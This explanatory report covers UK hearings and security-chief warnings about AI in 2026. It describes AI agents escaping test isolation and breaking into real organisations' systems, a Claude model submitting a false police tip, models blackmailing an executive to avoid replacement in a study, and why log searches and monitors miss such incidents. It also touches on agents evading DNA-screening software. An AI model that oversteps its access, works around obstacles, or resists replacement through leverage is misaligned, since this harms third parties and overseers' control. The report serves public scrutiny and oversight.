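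Developers also keep records of what their agents did, and can search them later. OpenAI's break-in prompted a review of more than 141,000 test runs by Anthropic, which found three cases of its Claude models breaking into the systems of real organisations, PBS reported. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic later widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found a fourth, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. All four happened in tests that the same outside partner had built. The partner told Claude in the instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet.

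The fourth case shows why such searches are difficult. Reasoning about whether a model has permission is fairly easy to search for, but this model's records contained very little of it. According to SecurityWeek, 87% of its reasoning treated the systems it was attacking as part of the exercise, and only 1% raised the possibility that they belonged to someone else. A search for signs of guilt or hesitation could easily have missed the incident. Anthropic considered the four incidents narrow in scope because Claude kept to the exercise it had been set and never tried to hide what it had done. An incident would be harder to find in the records if the model did try to hide its actions.

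A later search also cannot prevent the harm, and it depends on someone thinking of the right thing to look for. After July, OpenAI reviewed millions of past runs with software adjusted to detect the kinds of behaviour seen in the Hugging Face incident, so the review was best suited to finding similar incidents.

Outsiders can discover incidents that the developer has missed or chosen not to publish, as Hugging Face, the Nightingale Collective and Transluce all did without relying on OpenAI. But a victim sees only its own systems and may not be able to tell whose agent attacked it. Independent researchers need some public trace to follow. The DSEwiki posts were found because the site had kept a history of deleted pages. An agent that reads a private file may leave nothing for an outsider to find.

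### Anthropic's review of 9 October

Four days before the hearing, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. It disclosed that Claude had acted on real websites in ways nobody at the company had intended, including on sites run by US government agencies. One incident escaped every method of detection for weeks.

On 18 July Anthropic set a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One of the pages was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Claude submitted a form indicating that it might have information about one of the killings, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

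No monitor stopped the submission, and the police didn't notice it because the website marked it as spam and never forwarded it to them. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip* (2026) reported that they learned of it on 7 October, when Anthropic told them. That was 81 days after the event. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (2026) reported that the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it, which they put at two months, "unacceptable".

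Anthropic's first large search probably could not have found the tip, because it looked for models that had reached the internet from test environments that should have been sealed off. Claude Haiku 4.5 was supposed to be using live websites, so its internet access was not a warning sign. The problem was one particular thing it did there. To find that, the company had to search its records for models that were allowed to use the web but had done something unwanted on it.

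The tip did no known damage to a murder investigation, and Anthropic called the impact of the cases minimal. It attributed most of them to what it calls persistence, in which Claude works around an obstacle when it should stop. OpenAI used the same word for one cause of the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic notified each agency involved, briefed the White House, began changing its training and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

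The case is better evidence about how such incidents are detected than about how dangerous they are. A week after the tip, Anthropic could probably have said truthfully that it knew of no case in which Claude had given false information to the police, but this would have given no assurance that none existed.

### An illustration with invented numbers

Simple arithmetic shows how much a search can fail to rule out even when it finds nothing. The numbers here are invented and do not describe OpenAI or any other company.

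Suppose a developer's agents completed 10 million runs in a year. The developer picks 100,000 at random, and reviewers who would catch every incident find none. If the true rate of incidents per run is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^100,000. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%, so at any higher rate the chance of a clean sample would be less than 5%.

Solving (1 − *p*)^100,000 = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/100,000. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper bound on the rate is about 3/*n* when *n* runs contain no incidents. At a rate of 3 in 100,000, 10 million runs would contain about 300 incidents. That is the upper limit at 95% confidence, and the real number could be zero.

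Reviewers and monitors miss some incidents. If they catch only a share *s* of the incidents they look at, the bound rises to about 3/(*s* × *n*).

| Share of incidents that the review catches | 95% upper bound on the rate | Incidents this allows in 10 million runs |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 in 100,000 | about 300 |
| 50% | 6 in 100,000 | about 600 |
| 10% | 30 in 100,000 | about 3,000 |

Checking more runs can rule out many more incidents, even if the check is less reliable. Suppose an automated monitor that detects one incident in ten scans all 10 million runs and raises no alarm. At the same level of confidence, there were at most 28 incidents, compared with up to 300 after a perfect review of a small sample. But this calculation assumes that the monitor has the same one-in-ten chance of detecting every incident. If it cannot detect a certain kind of behaviour, it will miss every example,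 however many runs it scans.

To rule out a single bad run among 10 million with 95% confidence, even perfect reviewers would need to examine 9.5 million.

The sample also has to be random, as Anthropic's real figures show. Its first review found three incidents in 141,000 runs. At that rate, 481 million transcripts would contain about 10,000 incidents, but the wider search found only one more. The most likely reason is that the first review concentrated on cybersecurity tests, in which models were already attacking things. Another possible reason is that the larger search caught a smaller share of the incidents present. We can't tell from the totals alone which explanation is right.

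Instead of a promise, a developer could more usefully tell MPs how many runs it had searched, how it had chosen them, and what share of incidents its monitors caught when staff planted examples in the records. OpenAI's statement of 28 July properly covered only what the company had found so far, but it gave none of these details, so readers could not judge how likely it was that the company had missed other incidents.

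## Did the other witnesses support or contradict OpenAI?

The former employees who spoke first on 13 October made far stronger criticisms than OpenAI conceded, but they did not contradict its one reported answer, that it would not rule out further incidents. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, told the MPs that the industry was building increasingly powerful models without knowing how to control them. The two sides differed over OpenAI's attitude to risk. On outside testing, most of the other companies' published positions were close to OpenAI's, and Meta's was the furthest away.

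### Kokotajlo and Adler on OpenAI

Kokotajlo worked on AI governance at OpenAI and left in April 2024. Koopman reported that Kokotajlo told the Committee he had felt "pressure to mince my words a bit" in public, and that some internal research and forecasts had been blocked from publication. He could know both at first hand. His remark that risk tolerance was "catastrophically high" covered the whole industry, so it went beyond what he had seen as an employee. He had also left two years before the incidents of 2026.

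Kokotajlo told the MPs about pressure on serving staff, and a dispute from the time he left OpenAI partly supports him. The company had been asking departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused. When the terms became public in May 2024, Sam Altman said he had not known about them and was embarrassed, and OpenAI released former employees from them. The agreements applied to departing rather than serving staff, but OpenAI had still given people a financial reason to keep quiet.

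Steven Adler, who worked on safety at OpenAI for about four years until late 2024, told the MPs that colleagues had resisted describing the technology as "dangerous". He added that whether it is dangerous "does not depend on whether you call it dangerous", but acknowledged that the culture may have changed since he left.

That concession matters because OpenAI's later conduct is mixed. In September 2026 it started publishing cases of misbehaviour by its own models and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which suggests that it no longer avoids admitting danger. But it announced its disclosure rules only after outside researchers had exposed its agents' takeover of a German wiki. Adler's evidence is a good guide to OpenAI up to 2024, but a weak one to the company as it was when Tom Duff Gordon represented it.

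Kokotajlo's point about control is stronger, because OpenAI's own account of what happened in July supports it. The company's isolation measures failed, and staff allowed the tests to resume without understanding how the agents had been getting out. His point about risk tolerance is harder to judge. OpenAI shelved a finished model and kept its largest training run on hold, which shows that it won't accept every risk, but not that the level of risk it does accept is right.

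The Committee put the former employees' evidence to the companies within the hour, but its statement the next day does not include OpenAI's reply. OpenAI had answered similar criticism in June 2024, when Kokotajlo and other current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter asking for the right to warn the public. The company said it was proud of its safety record, agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, and had an anonymous hotline for staff concerns. A hotline helps employees raise problems inside the company, but does little for an employee who wants to publish a worrying forecast.

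In the summary of Koopman's article, a former OpenAI researcher describes an Anthropic employee's view of a 5% chance that AI would plot against people. It is unclear from the summary whether the employee was estimating the risk or calling it acceptable. Either way, this is a second-hand account of one person's opinion, and it concerns a different company.

### What Lynch and Irving could add

The Committee's statement names neither Aengus Lynch nor Geoffrey Irving. Their backgrounds gave them knowledge that Kokotajlo and Adler lacked.

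The Committee described the panel as former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, and Lynch is the most likely of the four to have come from Anthropic. In 2025 he was lead author of a study, published by Anthropic, that tested 16 models from several developers, including all four companies at the hearing. The researchers gave each model control of a fictional company's email and let it discover that it was about to be replaced. Many of the models, including OpenAI's, tried to blackmail the executive responsible. The setting was artificial and the researchers had left the models few other options, so the results do not show how often this would happen in ordinary use. The experiment gave Lynch direct knowledge of how the companies' models behave under pressure, which is a separate matter from how OpenAI treats its staff.

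Irving left OpenAI in 2019, so his inside knowledge of the company is the oldest on the panel. He then worked at Google DeepMind and later became chief scientist of AISI. He was the only one of the four who had worked on both sides of the voluntary arrangement between AISI and the developers, so he was well placed to tell the MPs what companies let the institute see in practice.

The panel was concerned partly that AI was developing faster than the safeguards, and later evidence supports the part about AI's speed. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at "around twice the rate" seen between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, with substantial uncertainty. White told the Committee in December that Anthropic broadly agrees. Kokotajlo and Adler both left OpenAI during the slower period,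 so if OpenAI has sped up in a similar way, neither has seen its present pace from the inside.

### Compulsory testing

The Committee's statement does not attribute a position on testing, reporting or stopping a release to any single company. The companies' statements and actions elsewhere are a reasonable guide to the policies their witnesses came to defend, though some date from after the hearing and none were given as evidence to the MPs.

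*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that, a month before the hearing, leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before deployment. The idea came from a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, which proposed an American-led organisation similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. That authority is funded by the securities industry and oversees US stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal regulator. It can fine and expel its members, so a body modelled on it could have real power. The new body would also be American, so Owen Larter of Google DeepMind could have supported it fully before the MPs without accepting any role for a British regulator.

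OpenAI's position overlapped with Google's but relied more on legislation. Rubio-Licht reported that, besides its request to Congress, OpenAI was backing the FRONTIER bill, a proposed US law on advanced AI.

Anthropic also wants legislation. White wrote that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published five principles for AI safety laws in the week of 30 November. One would keep humans involved by limiting the speed of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems. A test before release would miss the danger from this process, because the improvement would happen inside the company.

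Meta had shown the least enthusiasm for outside rules. In July 2025 it refused to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the EU's AI Act. The code explains how developers can comply with the Act and covers model evaluation and the reporting of serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta still had to comply with the Act, so the disagreement was partly about how to do so.

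### Incident reporting

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, reporting the incident was not mandatory. Arnold and Llerena, two legal commentators, argued in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) that the case showed the need for better information-sharing requirements. In a letter of 4 September, published by the House of Commons, Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked Britain's AI minister what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether he thought them adequate.

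The bill that OpenAI supports shows what a duty might look like. According to *congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, a developer would have to report a "critical safety incident" to the federal government within 72 hours. Three of the four triggers require no actual harm:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model;
- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this;
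- the developer loses control of a model.

The commentary, whose writer is not a lawyer, reads the last of these as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment. On that reading, the bill would have applied to OpenAI well before July. In late May, about six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, one of its teams saw an agent getting onto the internet without permission. If the 72 hours had started then, the government would have heard about the problem while there was still time to prevent the attack. If they had started with OpenAI's security alert on 19 July, the company's public statement two days later would have met the deadline. The difficulty is therefore deciding when a company knows enough to have to report.

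Anthropic had also supported a legal duty to report incidents. In 2025 it endorsed a California law that requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. Google's nearest commitment is to the EU code, which includes reporting serious incidents. Meta must report such incidents in Europe under the AI Act but declined the code, which sets out the duty in more detail.

None of this shows how much the four companies would tell a British authority. A company that already reports to US or EU authorities could send the same report to the UK with little extra work, which makes it harder to justify opposing a UK reporting duty outright.

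### Stopping a release

Two of the four companies have chosen to hold back a model. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra two weeks before the hearing. David Reed, a Conservative MP, tabled a parliamentary question on 30 November that referred to a decision by Anthropic to pause the release of its next frontier model. The minister neither confirmed nor disputed this in reply.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, co-hosted by the UK, all four companies had also promised to define levels of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below those levels. The promise is weaker than it sounds because each company sets its own levels and decides whether a model has reached them. Byrne had asked in his letters about outside control, and OpenAI's proposal to Congress comes closest to accepting it.

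Even the FRONTIER bill may not give the government a general power to halt OpenAI's work. The same commentary argues that the bill would let the government see a great deal but act only on large events. OpenAI could therefore support the bill and still oppose such a power without contradicting itself.

A power to stop also works differently for models with open weights, which anyone can download and run. Meta built much of its reputation in AI on releasing such models. A regulator can order a company to switch off a model that runs on the company's own servers, but nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded. The decision to stop an open-weight model therefore has to come before release, and a discovery as late as those OpenAI made in August and September would not help.

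### Was there "disarray among the tech giants"?

Byrne used this phrase the day after the hearing but did not say who had disagreed with whom. Three occasions when the companies could accept or avoid outside scrutiny provide a rough test of the description.

| Company | Signed the EU code of practice in 2025 | Named in the September 2026 talks on a testing body | Agreed in December 2026 to hire outside auditors |
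|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | No | No | Yes |

The agreement on auditors is the most recent and the broadest. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies would hire them by 31 December. Together with Nvidia and SpaceX, they also set dates in January for standards on controlling their models and for reviews by their boards.

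By this measure, three of the companies mostly agreed before the hearing, and Meta had moved towards them within two months of it. Anthropic's Amodei called in September for companies to "pace the frontier", and OpenAI's policy paper used almost the same phrase. "Disarray" is too strong if Byrne meant that the companies disagreed about whether they need outside checks.

It is fairer as a description of the details. Google's proposal centres on an industry body and OpenAI's on federal checks, while Anthropic would limit how fast AI can improve itself. Those ideas could fit into one system, but they give the decisive power to different people. The four policy representatives may also have answered less clearly than their companies' publications suggest, and Byrne heard their answers in person.

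Even if the companies agreed, an auditor hired by the company it inspects would have a reason to be lenient, as the history of financial auditing shows. The FRONTIER bill would require the US Congress's audit office to report every year on whether AI auditors remain independent of the industry. A related problem is that Anthropic gave internal data to the evaluator METR but refused to show MPs the passages it had redacted. Byrne replied that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that companies were "prioritising competition with their peers over public safety".

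### AISI and the officials

The last panel could have told the MPs whether the government was able to check what the companies had just said. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, sat with Cat Little of the Cabinet Office and Alexandra Jones of the business department. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, holds his post in those two departments.

The government's record on access to models supports OpenAI's claim that it cooperates. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in September. In June a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of only "a handful of organisations" to have had access to both Mythos and Fable, two Anthropic models, before release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications* (2026). Mythos 5.1 was reportedly an exception three months later, which shows how much early access depends on the company's choice.

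Pre-release access also does not cover models that a company never intends to release, such as the one that did most of the damage in July. The Committee found in its November report that Britain had no mandatory reporting and no legislative framework for frontier AI safety, so developers did not have to tell AISI about incidents.

On legislation, Byrne said senior officials had admitted that the government "has still not decided how or when it will act". Narayan had already told him much the same three weeks earlier, writing that every potential intervention was still under consideration. In that letter, Narayan also denied having written to Cabinet colleagues about AI regulation the week before, and pointed Byrne to an article he had published in The Times.

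Under the government's rules, civil servants give evidence to select committees on behalf of ministers, so Little and Jones could not have announced a policy that ministers had not agreed. Their answer is good evidence that no decision was ready to announce on 13 October, but weak evidence of what ministers were leaning towards. Seven weeks later the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, set out principles for AI safety and still called it "the start of a new conversation about AI", according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026).

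## What did MI5 warn of, and what is its AI centre for?

In his speech of 13 October 2026, Sir Ken McCallum warned that terrorists were already trying to use AI to prepare attacks, and that it might one day help them make biological weapons. He also described AI as a risk in itself, even when nobody misuses it. MI5's new AI Threat Assessment Centre (AITAC) exists to tell the government which AI threats are real. The speech was largely about Russia, Iran and terrorism.

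### Misuse that MI5 has already seen

McCallum said MI5 had "caught terrorists" trying to use AI to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack, Constantin reported. Reconnaissance is the study of a target before an attack, such as when a building is busy and who guards it. McCallum's statement was his firmest claim about AI, because it rests on MI5's own cases. But he described only attempts. The press reports don't give the number of cases, and none has him saying that AI made a suspect more dangerous. That would be uplift, the ability a person gains from AI beyond what they would have without it. A suspect who asks a chatbot for a building's opening hours has used AI for reconnaissance, but gets no uplift if the hours are on the building's website.

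McCallum said AI was "supercharging" the contest between attackers and defenders in cyber security, according to Reuters. Some coverage left out the defenders. The headline of Ronald and Paton Walsh's CNN report described AI as supercharging "rising threats", and Khanna (2026), in *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head*, wrote that it was supercharging the country's cyber security challenges. The break-in at Hugging Face in July illustrates both sides of the contest, since AI agents carried out the attack and AI-assisted monitoring detected it. Which side gains more probably depends on how quickly organisations can repair the flaws that AI finds.

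Reuters lists propaganda tailored to individuals among the things AI is already producing, while Constantin describes it as something AI can produce. In her commentary on the speech, Farah Pandith, an expert on extremism at the Council on Foreign Relations, gave a real example of AI propaganda. After the 2024 attack on a Russian concert venue, supporters of Islamic State used AI to generate a newsreader in a helmet and combat fatigues, who appeared on a platform affiliated with the group. This shows how cheaply a small group can now produce a news programme, but every viewer saw the same newsreader, and tailoring propaganda to one person's grievances is a further step.

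### Drones and biological weapons

McCallum said AI-enabled drones added "a new twist". An ordinary drone usually depends on a radio link to its pilot, which defenders can jam. A drone that can find its way or recognise a target with its own software may keep flying when the link fails.

It is unclear whether MI5 has caught a terrorist trying to use an AI-enabled drone. *MI5 is woefully underprepared for the next foreign terror threat* (Adler, 2026) quotes McCallum mentioning the drones alongside terrorists and their methods of attack. Khanna's summary describes terrorists as already trying to use them, but McCallum's words could also mean that the technology is making an existing problem harder. Drones without AI are certainly part of the threat. McCallum cited an attempt to destroy a cargo plane in Germany with an explosive-laden drone as an example of Russian hybrid warfare, and CNN's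 report of that case doesn't mention AI.

Reuters reported that his greatest concern was terrorists misusing AI to develop biological weapons or even create new pathogens. This has not happened. CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons* (2026) quotes him in its headline. CNN reported that he was also concerned that, without effective guardrails from governments, AI might give fairly unskilled people and groups what he called a "capability uplift".

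That remark is a conditional forecast, not a report of a plot. MI5's worry is still reasonable, because a single successful attack with a contagious disease could kill far more people than a bomb. But MI5's usual sources, such as informants and intercepted messages, can show that a group wants a biological weapon without showing whether AI would help the group make one. That question is for biologists and people who test AI models, and they disagree about the answer.

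### AI as a danger in itself

McCallum also argued that history had given people "no experience of facing an actor which is smarter than we are" and which could out-think them, so they have no earlier cases to learn from. This argument did not depend on terrorists or hostile states. He did not claim that an AI this capable already exists or that it would be hostile.

This is a particular problem for a security service, which learns from how earlier plotters behaved, whom they contacted and what made them give up. MI5 also relies on human weaknesses. In his speech the year before, *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025*, McCallum (2025) warned people who take money from Russia for spying or sabotage that their paymasters would abandon them, and said he wanted Britain's adversaries to "think twice". Software doesn't fear prison or expect to be paid, so there is no obvious way to deter it with similar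 warnings.

However, a lack of experience with smarter actors is not evidence that they would be dangerous. People have no experience of one behaving well either, so the argument supports preparing for such an AI more than it supports any prediction about it. An AI could also be smarter than people in only some ways. An agent that was better than any human at hacking could still depend on computers and electricity that people control. That dependence is somewhat reassuring, but only if someone notices the problem and acts in time. OpenAI missed several chances to stop its agents before they broke into Hugging Face.

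McCallum supported his warning partly with his own record. Khanna reported him as saying that in 30 years at MI5 he had received reports of "untold thousands of threats" and that he was "not easy to alarm". That experience gives more weight to what he says about terrorists than to what he says about AI as a danger in itself, because he argues that nobody has relevant experience of that danger.

### What had changed since October 2025

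McCallum raised AI near the end of his 2025 speech, as "one last risk I can't ignore", and spent roughly a tenth of the text on it. About half of that passage concerned "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control". He presented these as a potential future risk and said he would choose his words carefully, given the danger of hype.

| Subject | October 2025 | October 2026 |
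|---|---|---|
| Terrorists | Would-be terrorists try to use AI for propaganda, weapons research and reconnaissance | MI5 has caught terrorists trying to use AI for reconnaissance and methods of attack |
| Cyber security | Hostile states use AI to sharpen their attacks | AI speeds up both attack and defence |
| Biological weapons | No mention | The misuse that worries McCallum most |
| AI as a danger in itself | Autonomous systems may evade human control | People have never faced an actor smarter than they are |
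| Response | MI5, the signals intelligence agency GCHQ and AISI should be "thinking deeply" | A new assessment centre inside MI5 |

McCallum's remarks about terrorists changed least. His remarks on AI itself changed more than they may seem to have, because an AI can evade control without being smarter than people. It can escape through a flaw that nobody was watching. OpenAI's agents did roughly that in July 2026, so the risk McCallum had called a future one had already produced a real case by the time of his second speech. This could naturally have influenced him, but the reports of the speech don't quote him on OpenAI's agents.

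The earlier speech was also more balanced than some readers may have realised. Holden (2025) quoted McCallum's assurance, for Reuters, that he was "not forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios" but left out the next sentence, in which he called himself a tech optimist on the whole. McCallum also said that MI5 uses AI to search large collections of images for the one with a gun in it, and suspects' messages for a buried phrase that reveals an assassination plot. In 2026, Khanna reported that the intelligence agencies were working with AISI to keep an edge over people who want to misuse AI.

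### AI's place in the whole speech

The biggest change McCallum described in October 2026 was the growth of threats from foreign states. MI5's caseload of such threats had quadrupled in a decade, and the agency was devoting more resources to them than during the Cold War. Its work on hostile states was now about as large as its work on terrorism.

He called Russia "aggressor number one". Its campaign of sabotage, cyber attacks and other hostile acts stays below the level that would bring a direct response from NATO. Other countries have expelled more than 1,000 Russian officials since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, so Russia increasingly pays criminals to act for it. One man has been charged with preparing to sabotage a drone factory in Swindon.

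Operations connected to Iran, many of them aimed at Jewish communities, had led to more than 50 arrests in the UK. McCallum said Iran had also become interested in harder targets such as military sites. AP's *MI5 chief says Iran is targeting military sites* (2026) quoted him describing a suspected plot at RAF Fairford, an air base that American forces use, as "not unique". Russia and Iran both deny such activity. McCallum also spoke of Chinese espionage and the first convictions for national security offences connected to Beijing.

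MI5's chief still considered a terrorist attack highly likely. According to Anadolu Agency's *UK faces rising threat from far-right terrorism, warns MI5 chief*, the most marked trend of the past year was a rise in cases where extreme anti-immigration and anti-Muslim grievances were turning into terrorist intent. MI5 had investigated a 13-year-old with extreme right-wing views, and its findings helped a foreign partner prevent a lethal attack.

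Many of these claims involve an arrest, a place or a court case, so journalists and juries can eventually test them. The reported claims about AI offer much less to check. But a count of subjects would understate AI's importance to MI5, because the other adversaries also use AI. If Russian hackers write malicious code with a chatbot, the case is both a Russian threat and an AI threat.

### How the AI Threat Assessment Centre works

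AITAC is part of MI5 and draws on experts from three other bodies: AISI, which has expertise in how the models behave; the National Crime Agency, which investigates serious and organised crime; and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a part of GCHQ that helps organisations defend themselves against hackers. Together they produce "all-source" assessments, which combine secret intelligence with published research and other open information. McCallum said the aim was to "separate the bluster from the realities".

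MI5 already had two centres of this kind. The Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre, which opened in 2003, brings together analysts from across government and sets the national threat level for terrorism. The Joint State Threats Assessment Team does similar analysis on hostile countries. Both provide judgements for ministers, police forces and other agencies to use, but neither runs investigations or makes arrests.

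Asked how AITAC would work, McCallum said it would give the government "a single version of the truth", according to a Politico Europe report that Constantin cites. Without it, departments might offer competing views. For example, if a company released a model that was unusually good at biology, the business department might see an opportunity for British laboratories, while the Home Office might see a danger. Each could bring its own experts, and ministers would have to decide who was right about the science before deciding what to do. With AITAC, both departments would start from the same assessment and argue only about policy.

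Senior figures had publicly disagreed about Russia that week. Adler reports that the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, had appeared on a podcast episode that featured claims about Russian propaganda's effect on the 2016 Brexit referendum. McCallum then said that Russian trolls "who didn't appear to do all that much" would be delighted to be front-page news again. Adler called this the closest he had seen an MI5 chief come to publicly rebuking a sitting prime minister.

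A single assessment can also mislead every department at once if it is wrong. In May 2005 the terrorism centre lowered the national threat level, six weeks before suicide bombers killed 52 people in London. Parliament's intelligence committee later found that the decision was not unreasonable given the intelligence available. AI is harder to assess than terrorism because even specialists disagree about what the models can do. An honest assessment would have to record those disagreements, which would make it less of a single version of the truth.

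### What MI5 has not made public

MI5 has not published AITAC's budget, staff numbers or powers. The budget may never be public, because the government normally publishes one combined budget for MI5, MI6 and GCHQ. If AITAC follows the two older centres, it will have no power to order a company to hand over a model or delay a release. Nothing MI5 has announced suggests it will have such powers.

The most important unknown is how much AITAC can see of the companies' models. This matters less for judging whether terrorists are using AI, since investigators can examine suspects' phones and computers. But the best evidence on whether an AI agent might escape its developer's control is in the developer's own test records. AISI sees only what companies agree to show it, and it isn't publicly known whether it can pass on to AITAC what they tell it in confidence. If it can't, AITAC will have to judge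 the risk of escapes largely from published reports.

It is also unclear how much of AITAC's work will concern AI as a danger in itself. The National Crime Agency and the NCSC mainly deal with people who commit crimes or attack computers. Of the three outside bodies, only AISI specialises in models that act against their developers' intentions. This membership suggests that AITAC will spend most of its time on people misusing AI, at least at first.

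MPs will probably learn little about this through Liam Byrne's Committee, because the Intelligence and Security Committee, a separate group of MPs and peers, oversees MI5. That committee can examine secret material, but it takes most of its evidence in private and removes sensitive passages before publishing its reports.

### Criticism of the speech

Adler, who worked alongside MI5 on and off for 20 years, wrote on the website UnHerd that the speech "read like the script of a spy movie". He argued that MI5 is not apolitical. Its officers are a kind of civil servant, and part of its mission is to survive the competition for public money. This gives it a reason to talk about frightening new threats.

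This is a good reason to ask MI5 for evidence, but it doesn't show that the warning is false. McCallum volunteered that the misuse he feared most had not happened, and his remark about Russian trolls played down a threat he could easily have exaggerated. Both count against the idea that he was only seeking money. AITAC cannot settle the matter, because it is part of MI5 and its assessments may affect how much money MI5 receives.

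Adler also objected that McCallum had praised MI5's success against far-right plots without explaining that most of them take place online, where they are easier to catch early. If he is right, using AI may also make some terrorists easier to catch early, because a plotter who consults a commercial chatbot can leave a record with the company. Running a downloaded model on a private computer leaves no such record.

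Pandith's criticism was almost the opposite. She thought McCallum was right to emphasise AI and that initiatives such as AITAC made sense, but she wanted him to say more about how young people become extremists. He mentioned algorithms, the software that chooses what people see on social media, only briefly, and she thought he understated their role in drawing teenagers into violent extremism. She also pointed out that he never used the word "hate", although hate crimes in England and Wales had risen by 7% in the year to March 2026.

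MI5 is not on record as replying to either critic, but McCallum had already partly addressed Pandith's criticism in his 2025 speech. He said that one in five of the previous year's 232 terrorism arrests were of children under 17, and announced a team of specialists to work on cases involving adolescents and mental illness. The police, not MI5, deal with most hate crime, which may explain why he left it out. Her point about algorithms is harder to dismiss, because the software that recommends videos to teenagers is a form of AI and has been in use much longer than chatbots. A speech about the dangers of AI could reasonably have given it more than a passing mention.

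### Later warnings from other security chiefs

Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, spoke at the November launch of its annual review, *The State of the Cyber Nation*. *Richard Horne's speech at the NCSC Annual Review 2026 launch* (Horne, 2026) begins with a woman running for an underground train, whose life takes one of two courses depending on whether she catches it.

Blaise Metreweli, the head of the foreign intelligence service MI6, also argued in early December that the outcome depends on people's choices. "What we all do next really counts," she said in a speech about AI at the Doha Forum, an international conference in Qatar. CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement* (2026) reported that she told the world to prepare for "a period of broad, complex cyber disruption", which she expected to be driven by flaws that AI discovers. McCallum had described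 a contest that AI was speeding up for both sides. Metreweli's forecast suggests that, for a time at least, attackers will find flaws faster than organisations can repair them.

She also asked AI developers in the United States and China to open their models to independent testing before release, according to *UK spy chief seeks AI crisis hotlines with China* (Lin, 2026). Her reason, quoted in *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines* (Constantin, 2026), was that "released models cannot be recalled". That is literally true of open-weight models, and even a company that can switch its model off can't undo what people have already done with it. MI6 has no power over AI developers, so her request depends on their goodwill or on governments passing laws.

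Her call for crisis hotlines with China came soon after McCallum had accused the country of spying on Britain, but it fits his argument in 2025 that there were good security reasons to keep up a substantive relationship with Beijing. AI adds another reason. Hugging Face could not tell at first whose agents had attacked it. If a British power company suffered a similar attack and it were traced to computers in China, the government would urgently need to know whether it was deliberate or a Chinese developer's accident. A hotline would let the government ask, though it would still have to decide whether to believe the answer.

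## How strong is the evidence that AI could help someone make a biological weapon?

Sir Ken McCallum's greatest worry about AI misuse is that terrorists will use it to make a biological weapon. This has not happened yet, so researchers have to estimate the risk from experiments. The evidence is strong that current models answer difficult written questions about viruses better than most specialists, and fairly strong that models help beginners with biology tasks on a computer. It is much weaker for helping beginners in a laboratory. In the largest public trial, people with AI did no better overall than people with only the internet, but the trial used models from mid-2025 and was small enough that it could have missed a moderate effect.

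### How researchers measure uplift

Researchers can express uplift, the extra ability that AI gives a person, as a ratio or as a difference. If 10 out of 100 people complete a task with AI and 5 out of 100 complete it without, AI has doubled the chance of success, or raised it by five percentage points. Both descriptions are correct, but the ratio sounds more alarming.

The result also depends on what the comparison group can use. The most useful comparison is with people who can search the internet, since almost anyone can.

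Researchers can give a model a written test, compare how people do on written or computer tasks with and without AI, or run the same comparison in a laboratory. Written tests are quick, but they measure how accurately the model answers, not what a person can do with the answers. Laboratory trials come closest to showing whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon, but they are slow and expensive.

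### Written tests

The Virology Capabilities Test consists of practical problems that virologists face when an experiment goes wrong. Shortly before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, outside testers gave the test to a version with the company's biological filters switched off. That version scored about 61%, compared with 21.6% for human experts, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

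The model also scored far higher than the median expert on SecureBio's other knowledge tests, but it was not consistently better than earlier models. It did slightly better than GPT-6 Astra on the virology questions but worse on tests of molecular biology and highly specialised knowledge. SecureBio found no clear jump in the model's biological abilities.

SecureBio also tested whether the model could carry out a task from start to finish. One test measures how well an AI agent can get around the software that companies that make DNA to order use to screen for dangerous sequences. With all its biological safeguards removed, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 69.8%, slightly below GPT-6 Astra's 72.8%. This result is more worrying than a high score on a quiz, because an attacker might need to evade such software, though they would still have to turn the DNA into a weapon.

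### Beginners at a computer

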